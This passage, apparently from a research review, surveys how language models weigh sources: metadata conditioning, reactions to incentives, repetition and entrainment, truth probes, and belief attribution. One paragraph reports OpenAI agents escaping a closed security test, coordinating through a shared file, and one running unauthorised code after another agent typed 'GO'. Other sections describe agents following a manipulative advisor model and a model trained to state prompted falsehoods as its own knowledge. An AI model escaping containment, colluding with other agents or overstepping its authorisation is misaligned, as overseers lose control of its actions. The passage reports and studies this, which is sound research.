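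Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, took the idea to real web pages with a method called MeCo. They put the domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The training penalty covered only the document, so the model could use the domain as a clue but didn't have to predict it. For the last tenth of training they left the domains out, because a model that had always had them did much worse without them. They then averaged the models' scores on ten tests of knowledge and common sense. These are the results for a model with 1.6 billion parameters:

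| Label in front of each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| None, with 50% more training text | 56.7 |
| Web domain | 56.7 |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| A short topic, written by another model | 56.6 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |

Labelling each document with its web domain helped the model as much as training on 50% more text. Replacing each domain with a random string worked equally well, so the label only had to show which documents shared a domain, not name it. Topic labels, which don't identify a source, worked about as well. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or that it may simply organise the text better without distinguishing good sources from bad. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

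Of the ten tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring belief, because it uses questions that people often get wrong. The score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 with domain labels, but it also rose to 37.8 with more unlabelled text, and the researchers trained each model only once. The test also doesn't show which source a wrong answer came from.

The labels did affect what the model wrote. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, an online forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address. The model had evidently learned that text from these sites differs, as a good predictor of authors should. It could have learned this and still absorbed just as many false claims from 4chan as from anywhere else.

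Later results on efficiency are mixed. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that a model trained on text with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. The advantage appeared only when the test prompts included five worked examples. They couldn't reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' exact procedure, and labels for topic or educational quality didn't speed up training.

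*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then found that quality labels do help if they are precise enough. Scores given to one decimal place were about as useful as web addresses, but rounding them to whole numbers removed the benefit. Putting labels after the document and training the model to predict them gave a smaller gain with some kinds of label. Predicting the web address would require a model to work out where a text came from, as a reader of unlabelled advertisements must, but it raised the average score only from 46.7 to 46.8. Both papers measured test scores, and neither measured whether the models accepted claims from some sources more readily than from others.

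Labels can even make a model worse at recognising a source without a label. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. For half of the strings, a label in front could reveal some or all of the five choices that made up the grammar. The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a string, without a label, and had them complete it.

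| Choices revealed in training | Correct after 5 symbols | Correct after 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 82% |
| 3 of 5 | 7% | 88% |
| All 5 | 0% | 83% |

When given only a short beginning of a text, the models trained with detailed labels were much worse at identifying which grammar it followed, apparently because they had come to depend on the label. With a longer beginning, they did as well as the other models or slightly better. If the same happens with real text, a model trained with labels might handle a whole advertisement well but fail to recognize the source of a single sentence that a user copies from it.

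Source-aware training, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds an identifier to each document during a short stage after the main training. The model can then cite the documents behind its answers, but this wouldn't by itself make it learn less from the supplement company's page.

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, suggests that more capable models trained with labels like these could learn to judge sources. It proposes this for future work and doesn't test it.

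### Labels that a model fills in

Most web pages don't name an author, and many have no reliable date. Abram Demski proposes a way to use labels despite these gaps, most fully in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*. Developers would label the author, date, topic and type of publication wherever they know them, and train the model to infer them elsewhere. They would also train it to write the text that a given author would have written on a given date.

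A model's judgements about who wrote a text should be consistent with the text it writes. In the earlier example of sellers and a laboratory, a favourable review had an 83% chance of coming from a seller, so a model that writes reviews in those proportions should answer 83% when asked how likely it is that a seller wrote a favourable one. If it answers 50%, Demski would penalise the inconsistency in training.

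He also warns that if most of the documents with an author's name are academic papers, a model may learn that any named author writes like an academic. The presence of a label would then affect the model's predictions regardless of who the author is. To prevent this, he suggests estimating the missing labels and the model's parameters together, improving each in turn, as Dawid and Skene did with answers and accuracies.

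Demski also suggested representing each author as a point in a mathematical space and looking for a direction that corresponds to being knowledgeable. Developers could then train a special author placed as far as possible in that direction. But they may not be able to identify the direction from the text alone, since an industry's publicists can agree with one another and write formally, just as experts can. Demski allows for further training on truthfulness at this stage. He presents the scheme as something to try and reports no experiments, so he hasn't shown that it improves efficiency or belief.

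If it worked, a user could ask what the supplement company would have written in a particular year and be more confident that the answer wasn't mixed with what its critics or a helpful chatbot would write. The answer would still be about the company, not about whether the supplement works.

### A source's name is not its incentive

A web address identifies a source but doesn't record what the source gains from being believed. A model might infer this from the documents that share the address, especially if they are full of prices and "buy now" buttons. But incentives can change between sentences on the same page. Suppose a supplement company's website makes 100 claims. The 95 about ingredients, prices and delivery are true, and the five about sleep are false. A learner that keeps one record per address will treat the site as 95% reliable and apply that figure to the sleep claims too. Krasheninnikov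 and colleagues' model adopted false statements from a source that was also 95% reliable, despite the evidence against those statements.

Separate records for each source and topic would help, but Dong and colleagues at Google found that many sites say too little on any one topic to build up a record. The wording of an address can also influence a model, even if the site has no record. Gao and colleagues improved their model's test scores by beginning prompts with www.factquizmaster.com, a site they made up. A seller could easily register a name that sounds just as respectable.

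A label showing whether the writer was paid would be more informative, because praise from a paid reviewer is weaker evidence than praise from an unpaid one. But the people who know about the payment often have a reason to hide it, so developers would have to investigate themselves or treat missing information with suspicion.

Stating a writer's motive may not be enough to stop a model from absorbing false claims. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on documents that opened with an explicit warning that somebody wanted the reader to believe something false, and the models mostly absorbed the claims anyway. A label might work better if it appeared throughout training, not only in fine-tuning, and if other text repeatedly confirmed it. The warnings also left the false sentences below them as plain assertions, whereas contextualization would rewrite each sentence to say who claimed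 it.

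## Do models discount interested sources in what they read?

Slocum and colleagues' models made little use of a warning in training but could easily use it in context. Models might therefore also discount an interested source more readily in context than in training.

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models discount interested sources. They studied motivational vigilance, which is vigilance about a speaker's motives rather than their competence. They compared models with human participants and with a formula for how much a recommendation should influence a listener.

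### What a recommendation is worth

The formula comes from earlier work by Oktar and colleagues. It assumes a speaker who cares partly about the listener and partly about personal gain:

speaker's payoff = *λ* × listener's gain + (1 − *λ*) × speaker's gain

Here *λ* is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for a pure altruist. The speaker expects the listener to take advice at face value, and usually picks the message with the higher payoff:

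probability of a message ∝ exp(*β* × expected payoff)

A speaker with a larger *β* pursues the payoff more consistently. The listener knows all this and infers the product's quality from the message, allowing for any uncertainty about the speaker's benevolence and gain.

Suppose a supplement is worth 1 to the listener if it works and −1 if it doesn't, a commission is worth 1 to the speaker, and *β* is 3. The speaker either recommends the supplement or advises against it, and if the listener doesn't buy, nobody gains or loses. The listener again starts at 20%. With these invented numbers, the formula gives:

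| Speaker | Commission | Recommends it if it works | Recommends it if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend (*λ* = 0.9) | No | 94% | 6% | 15 | 79% |
| Close friend | Yes | 95% | 8% | 11 | 74% |
| Acquaintance (*λ* = 0.5) | No | 82% | 18% | 4.5 | 53% |
| Acquaintance | Yes | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 32% |
| Stranger (*λ* = 0.1) | No | 57% | 43% | 1.3 | 25% |
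| Stranger | Yes | 95% | 92% | 1.04 | 21% |

The commission takes about 20 points off the acquaintance's recommendation but only about 5 off the close friend's and the stranger's. A close friend wouldn't recommend useless pills for money, and the stranger's recommendation carried little weight even without a commission. So a reader who subtracts the same amount whenever someone is paid will get most cases wrong.

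### Friends, strangers and commissions

Wu and colleagues first tested the simpler question of whether a model treats advice differently from information that nobody meant to give. Two players had to say how many more blue circles than yellow ones an image contained. One saw easy images and the other saw hard images with the same answers. The player with the hard images made a guess, then saw a number from the other player and could revise the guess. The number was either advice or the other player's real answer, seen in secret.

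GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, moved further towards another player's answer when they glimpsed it than when the player offered it as advice. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed. But the models became easier to sway when the researchers asked them to reason step by step. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's answer, whereas people moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for a glimpsed answer.

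The next experiment tested the formula. In scenarios about finance, property and medicine, 16 speakers recommended an option. The speakers paired four degrees of closeness, such as a stranger or a friend, with four incentives, such as nothing or $1,000. The model rated the option after each recommendation. In separate conversations, it rated how much it trusted each speaker and how attractive each incentive was. Wu and colleagues put those ratings into the formula and checked how closely its predictions tracked the model's ratings of the option. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

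| Model | Correlation with the formula | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The large conventional models did well, and their answers matched people's even more closely than the formula's. Small models did worse, and so did the reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1), which write out a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the recommendation was made to the model, but −0.14 when the model was helping a user who had received one.

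These scores measure consistency because the formula uses each model's own opinion of the speakers. A model that trusted every speaker too much could still score well if it trusted them in the right order. The comparison with people is a partial check on this.

### Three hundred sponsored segments

Wu and colleagues tested three models on real advertisements, which don't list the speaker's benevolence and fee. They took transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked the models how good each product was. They separately asked how trustworthy the channel was and how much it gained from the deal.

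The match with the formula almost disappeared. Across the three models and four ways of asking, the correlation averaged 0.06 and never exceeded 0.19. The researchers then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to the channel's intentions and incentives. The average rose to 0.18, and the gain was statistically significant in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and way of asking. GPT-4o improved most, from −0.01 to 0.31 in one version. Prompts about bias in general helped less.

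The fall in correlation from around 0.9 to 0.06 probably exaggerates how much worse the models got. The speakers in the scenarios varied widely in closeness and pay, while those on YouTube were all paid presenters, and a correlation shrinks when the things it compares hardly vary. The transcripts also contain details about the product that a sensible viewer would use but the formula leaves out. Nobody checked the quality of the products, so the experiment can't show that the models rated them too highly. It does show that a model's assessment of a product had almost nothing to do with its assessment of the person selling it, which is a problem in itself.

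Wu and colleagues suspect that long transcripts distract the models. With the added sentence, GPT-4o's correlation in one version was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of transcripts and zero for the longest quarter. I'd be careful with this comparison, since 6 of the 24 correlations in it are zero to 14 decimal places. Real ratings are very unlikely to produce that, so something may have gone wrong in the fitting.

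*Beyond Skepticism* adapted the three experiments to language teaching. It reports a correlation of 0.96 with human judgements when the prompt explained how to weigh a teacher's motives, but it used the same generation of models.

### Motives that models don't mention

If reminding models about incentives helps, they may not account for them often enough on their own. Wu and Shi's whistleblower study provides some evidence on this from much newer models. In the study's scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services nobody provided, and either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or the press. Gemma 4 rated the reporting doctor's self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower than people did on a six-point scale. Four Claude models, including Fable 5.1, also gave lower ratings than people did for self-interest and intent to harm.

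The difference was starker when Gemma answered in its own words. In a similar story about an insurance employee called Stephan, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people said he wanted to harm or embarrass his colleagues. Gemma said so in at most 1% of its answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. When they added a sentence about him moving an armchair instead, it was 7% or below.

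So the model can recognise a bad motive but seldom suggests one unless the text gives a reason to suspect it. The "buy now" button on the supplement page is such a reason, but a customer review that the company secretly paid for contains none. People's answers aren't a perfect standard, because nobody knows what an invented employee wanted, and people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers.

### Good names and repeated words

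A model can identify a source's reputation much more easily than the source's motive. *Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open models on reputation alone. Each model was given two tables about an invented person, company or event that differed in one detail, such as where a company had its headquarters. The researchers attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much each source's name changed the probability of the model's answer.

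The models consistently preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Of the 13 models, 11 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. None of these sources had a stake in the answer, so the experiment didn't test whether models consider motive. A government agency probably deserves more trust than an anonymous account on where a company is located, but perhaps less on the agency's own failures, and a model that knows only the usual order will miss this difference.

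Repetition was enough to overturn the order. The researchers set one government table against social media users in three ways:

| Social media side | Average change in the model's preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two users | 34 points |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30 points |
| One table that names two users | 6 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer whenever the table appeared twice. When it appeared once with two names on it, they generally kept the government's answer. This is nearly the opposite of what they should do, since a copy adds no evidence, while a second independent witness does.

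### Does text sway a model whatever its value as evidence?

Language models may favor a source's claim simply because it appears in the prompt. In 2025 Niu and colleagues described "contextual entrainment", the tendency of a language model to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in its prompt, relevant or not. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the finding to whole sentences in 26 models by comparing a sentence's average log-probability per word with and without that sentence in the prompt. For example, putting "Tokyo is part of France" before a question about which country Tokyo is in makes the false sentence a more probable answer.

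A sentence doesn't even have to be about the question. In an example from Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". They measured the raw score the model gives to "Berlin" before it turns scores into probabilities:

| Sentence in front of the question | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
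| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |

A drop of 2.3 in the score of "Berlin" cuts its odds to a tenth relative to any word whose score stays the same. The sentence about computers lowered that score almost as much as the lie about Munich did.

Entrainment can't be the whole explanation. The same table influenced a model more when it was attributed to an agency than to a username, and in Wu and colleagues' scenarios the same recommendation had more influence when it came from a friend. Models evidently weigh sources, but the mere presence of the words in the prompt has a separate effect that can be larger. Liu and Chu found that entrainment weakens as models grow, so it may matter less in the largest current models, but the prompt's effect on answers it didn't contain got stronger with size.

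Knowing the right answer only partly protects a model from being misled. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Some deference is reasonable when all your colleagues disagree with you, but this model gave way on questions it had always answered correctly. In the paper's main tests, a model was more likely to keep its correct answer if it also knew related facts, such as those about the rest of a mathematician's career.

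### Knowing better and repeating it anyway

*The SMeL Test* shows how little it can help a model to know that a source is bad. The researchers generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labelled each with a web address. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" when they had nothing reliable to go on. These are the failure rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good one, if there was one, imitated the New York Times:

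| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question that only the fan fiction covers | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Answer a question on which the two sources disagree | 28.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Summarise the topic from both sources | 45.7% | 56.2% | 10.0% |

All the models could identify the better sources when asked directly. Gemini described fan fiction in its reasoning as "creative writing, not a factual source", then included a grant programme from the story in its summary. The models mostly chose a good source when one was available, but most of them repeated a bad source's claims when they had no other.

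Newer models have replaced all of these. For 2026 models, the closest evidence on conflicting documents comes from *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), which gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B web pages that disagreed about 100 contentious questions. In every model's answers, just over half of the individual claims were supported by some pages and contradicted by others, not counting claims that were properly hedged. Prompts that asked for balance lowered this share by at most two percentage points, and one of them raised it for Qwen3.

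*Under the Influence* tested six 2026 models as agents, which act on a user's behalf. They had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best offer among real listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security hole. Alone, the models succeeded in 67% to 74% of tasks on average. Then another model, GPT-5, sent them suggestions as an "external advisor". GPT-5 knew the right answer and had been secretly told either to help or to mislead. Helpful advice raised success by 20 percentage points, and misleading advice cut it by 41.

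The agents could tell misleading advice from helpful advice. When the researchers asked them to rate the advisor's proposed action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), they gave misleading advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. They still followed much of the misleading advice. The researchers attribute this to naive trust, perhaps a result of training that rewards models for satisfying requests. Alternatively, the agents may judge the advice only when asked. With only 24 tasks, the percentages are rough, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

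*Under the Influence* recounts a similar case outside the study, in which OpenAI models broke out of a closed security test in July 2026 and used a shared file as a message board. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems. Another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The reluctant agent concluded, "Wow crucial: the GO authorization arrived!" and ran the unauthorised code. The message was evidence only that somebody had typed "GO", and the agent that typed it had no authority to give permission.

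### Remedies at reading time

An obvious remedy is to make a model think about its sources before it answers, but studies conflict on whether this helps. In the SMeL Test, reasoning models were better at choosing between sources that disagreed. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models fitted the formula worse, and step-by-step reasoning made conventional models more suggestible. One reason may be that reasoning helps when the prompt tells the model to look for bad sources, as the SMeL Test did, and otherwise gives the model more opportunity to generate reasons for accepting what it has read. *Whose Facts Win?* also tested a prompt telling models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition, which helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

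*Under the Influence* compared a warning with a more elaborate method. The warning said that the advice might be helpful or manipulative. The other method, which the researchers call a vigilance harness, keeps the advisor's words away from the decision:

1. One query extracts the action that the advisor recommends.
2. Another query rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice. Call the rating *v*.
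3. A third query chooses an action as if there were no advisor.
4. A program treats (1 + *v*)/2 as the likelihood that a helpful advisor would have recommended the action, and adjusts its trust in the advisor, which starts at 0.5.
5. If the two actions differ, the program follows the advice only if this trust is higher than the model's usual success rate.

Adding these gains and losses to the original effects of the advice gives the change in success compared with having no advisor:

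| Method | Misleading advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40.6 points | +19.9 points |
| Warning | −22.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Harness | −4.2 points | +2.7 points |

The harness removes nearly all the harm and nearly all the benefit. Deleting the advice unread would do about as well, scoring zero on both. The method's settings help to explain this. After one piece of good advice, trust rises to 0.5 + *v*²/4. For a model that usually succeeds 70% of the time, *v* has to be above 0.89 before the advice counts, and the average *v* for helpful advice was 0.54. An agent that makes many decisions with the same advisor could build up more trust, but the shopping and coding tasks allowed only one decision. Ignoring everyone may be the right policy for an agent surrounded by scams, but it isn't vigilance in Wu and colleagues' sense, which also requires learning from honest speakers.

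Retrieval systems can also weight documents by credibility before a model uses them. An earlier section described a reranking method that does this by type of source, but a rating for a whole type can't show which sources of that type have something to sell. *Whose Facts Win?* cites 2024 work in which Pan and colleagues trained models to take credibility into account as they write.

Training has had some success against repetition, though neither of the methods described here teaches a model anything about incentives. *Whose Facts Win?* trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 when a government agency disagreed with a social media user. The training examples had featured only newspapers and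 private individuals, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source. Xu and colleagues trained models to keep their answers stable across different contexts, which made newly learned facts about 30% less fragile.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten of them, roughly 1% of the total, from carrying information out of the text before the question. This recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text, and the models could still use most of the information in helpful text. But the five models were small and old, and the irrelevant text wasn't written to persuade. A sales pitch is about what the user asked, so the same method may not work on it.

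### Pages written for AI systems

People have already started writing for models. In February 2026 the journalist Thomas Germain posted a page on his own website ranking tech reporters by how well they eat hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026) reports that within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI answers at the top of Google Search, and ChatGPT were all repeating the ranking. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled.

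Nobody else had written about the subject, so the chatbots were in much the same position as the SMeL Test models that had only fan fiction as a source. A later experiment fits this explanation. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools cited it within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly failed. An invented concept has no competing pages, and a new supplement with an unusual name may have very few.

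Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. But *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why the rule is difficult to enforce at the source.

In June, Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that companies selling peptides had been spamming a Reddit forum for biohackers, people who experiment on their own bodies, to influence ChatGPT's and Google's answers. This is the case closest to the supplement company. Reddit is a sensible choice because models in the SMeL Test trusted it more than any other unreliable source. GPT-4o's summaries included the Reddit document's claim 60% to 79% of the time, even with a better source beside it. Spamming also repeats a claim many times. And if a seller posts as an ordinary customer, the page has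 no "buy now" button, so a model that discounted sellers perfectly would still have to detect that a seller wrote the post.

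## Do models keep what is said apart from what is true, and can they be trained to report it?

Researchers have tried to tell from a chatbot's internal activity whether it represents a claim as true or false when it repeats that claim from a seller's Reddit post.

### How a truth probe works

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, or activations, for every token. A truth probe is a linear probe that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

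probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*)))

Here the *a*s are activations, the *w*s are weights and *b* is a constant. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found the weights in four steps:

1. Take 800 true and 800 false statements.
2. Give each one to the model and record the activations at its last token.
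3. Find the weights that best separate the true statements from the false ones, with a penalty on large weights.
4. Repeat this for different layers, and keep a layer whose probe also works on sets of statements left out of the fitting.

Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier of this general kind in 2023, and in 2024 Marks and Tegmark reported that true and false statements lie on opposite sides of a simple boundary. However, *Not One Belief* (2026) cites later findings that such signals often fail to carry over from one dataset to another, and that a model may encode the right answer while giving a wrong one.

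The standing objection is that people supplied the labels. A true statement like "Paris is in France" is also one that people would call true and that other texts repeat, so a probe that measured either of those properties would pass the test in step 4. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. They put scores on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Their figures imply that falsehoods people used to believe, such as that light travels through an ether, scored about 0.38 in Llama 3.3 before any special training. We'd expect this if the probe partly measured how often people have asserted something, though these falsehoods may also just be harder to spot.

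Ravfogel and colleagues showed how such a signal can arise in a small model that has no built-in notion of truth. In their trained model, the numbers for a subject, such as France, and those for its usual attribute, Paris, roughly cancel when the model averages them. The numbers for France and Rome don't cancel, so what remains is small when a statement matches what the model has memorised and large when it doesn't. A later step rescales every list of numbers to a standard size, which lets a linear probe detect the difference.

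Ravfogel and colleagues think this is probably only one of several possible mechanisms. The signal seems to affect what larger models write. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, pushing the activations towards the "true" side tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses a likelihood ratio instead of a probe. The ratio compares how probable the model finds a claim's wording after a description of factual statements and after a description of non-factual ones. In English, true statements scored higher than false ones 78% of the time, and the average over eight languages was 69%. Asking the model directly and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" did about as well (74% and 69%). The objection to probes also applies here, because the ratio measures which claims tend to appear in text that people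 describe as factual, and sellers describe their own claims that way too.

### Playing a part

A probe that detects truth should score a statement the same whichever character the model is playing. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by having Llama 3.3 play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. Prompting alone made the model identify itself as the character every time. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character made it more convincing, but raised the probe's score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The researchers then had the fine-tuned model state one of these beliefs and asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It stood by the claim 14% of the time.

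Other kinds of training changed models more internally. After training on a narrow set of bad examples made models generally malicious, the probe scored falsehoods about historical atrocities 0.28 higher than before, and the models defended false claims 56% of the time. A method that trains a character from a written description of its values raised the probe's score by 0.12, and the model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time. So two models can defend falsehoods about equally often even when their internal changes, as measured by the probe, are quite different.

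*Social Priors* (2026) also found a stable probe, which the researchers fitted once on Qwen3-32B and applied to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. In every version, it ranked a true statement above a false one at least 94% of the time. Each version had learned to accept one description of the world and reject three others. In all 12 cases the researchers could test, negating the accepted claims lowered their scores and negating the rejected ones raised them. The probe therefore tracked what each model had learned, which depends on who wrote its training text.

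Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, got a much less reassuring result. They asked Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They supplied both possible answers in turn and recorded the activations at the word "yes" or "no". To summarise how well the probe worked, they added up the differences between its two scores:

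margin = sum over questions of (score for the right answer − score for the wrong answer)

A negative margin means that the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual.

In a warm-up test, a user told the model it was opposite day and it should reverse all its answers. After two examples, the margin became negative. The probe had evidently learned something closer to "the answer this conversation calls for" than to "true". The researchers therefore fitted a new probe on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to find something the prompt didn't reverse.

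The new probe failed as well. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The probe still worked on general science questions, but it reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. The share of questions that the model itself answered correctly changed in a similar way:

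| Questions about | No conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | not given |
| Chakras | 78% | not given | not given | 0% |

People can dispute the right answers about consciousness, so the chakras result is clearer. The researchers tried only a few conversations, but repeating the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies gave a similar result. The reversal was somewhat weaker in a version of Gemma with 12 billion parameters and barely appeared in one with 4 billion.

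Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations change to fit the role it is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the probe's output swung back and forth as the speaker changed. When the model wrote a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun instead, the probe's output on related questions hardly changed. If they are right, a truth probe can measure what the current speaker would assert. That would fit Andreas's view that a language model represents the beliefs of whichever author it is imitating.

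It isn't clear why role-play changed so little in Sturgeon and colleagues' study. They got similar results when they put the statement in the model's own reply, so its placement doesn't explain this. The choice of model may matter, since they used Llama and Qwen, and an earlier section described a signal that reversed in Gemma when it played a liar but changed less in Qwen. But Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the opposite-day reversal in a Qwen model, and *Not One Belief* found that a probe's reading in another Qwen model moved with whichever answer the model kept after the user spoke again.

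Researchers also need to define a model's belief before they can check whether a probe has found it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines it as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and checks consistency by asking each question five times. This definition gives probes a definite target during role-play, but it doesn't cover beliefs that the assistant never states.

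### Removing the source from a claim

Training can also erase a separation a model already makes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tried to build a model that would believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. This would let developers test how a model behaves when it holds a false belief, without training a new model for each belief. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of invented claims, each document preceded by its claim in the tag. Then they put new false claims in the tag and asked the model questions that depended on them.

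The researchers counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt. By this measure, 9% of the original model's answers counted as belief. The figure rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model often accepted a claim, but when it did, it almost always identified the source. The researchers scored that as a failure, though it is what a user would want from a chatbot that had just read the supplement page. The trained model presented the claim as its own knowledge, and in one case it invented supporting evidence and dismissed the truth as outdated.

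The researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they make more likely in the output. When the original model worked with a false claim, the lens often showed words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, these words were about as rare for the false claim as for a true one. So the trained model no longer seemed to register the claim as false, even though it gave the claim up fairly easily under repeated challenge, as an earlier section described.

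The trained model still credited the prompt more often when the claim was about recent news, presumably because it had no other information about the event. The researchers then trained the model further, rewarding it for not mentioning the prompt. They warn that this makes their measurements harder to trust, because the training targeted nearly the same thing they were measuring.

### What you believe and what is so

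A model that keeps claims apart from their authors should be able to say what someone believes even if the belief is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a benchmark called KaBLE. In one task, the model reads "I believe that X" and has to answer the question "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true.

Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the published results for 24 models and 13,000 questions. Models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. For beliefs attributed to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X", the drop was only 1.6%. The drops for older models were 38.6% and 15.5%.

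The good results for Mary suggest that these models can represent a false belief, and that something else goes wrong when the believer is the user. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found that phrasing is a likely cause. They ran the first-person task on ten open models with 18 phrasings. With "I vaguely remember that X", models were 50 percentage points more accurate when X was true than when it was false, but with "I seriously doubt that X", they were 14 points less accurate when X was true. The larger models nearly always did well when the user claimed to be between 0% and 80% confident, but at 100% their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points.

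In many of their written chains of thought, the models answered a different question, whether X was true. When X was false, they were right 25% of the time if they checked the facts in the chain, and 76% of the time otherwise. For phrasings such as "I believe" and "I think", accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% when Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check the facts, and fell to 37% when they told the models that they must. The models already had the ability to answer the intended question, but were mostly answering the wrong one.

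The models took a belief's falsehood as a reason to deny that somebody held it, which is the opposite of credulity. Nguyen and Salim reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the words of the claim as it answered. Its accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other models improved little or not at all.

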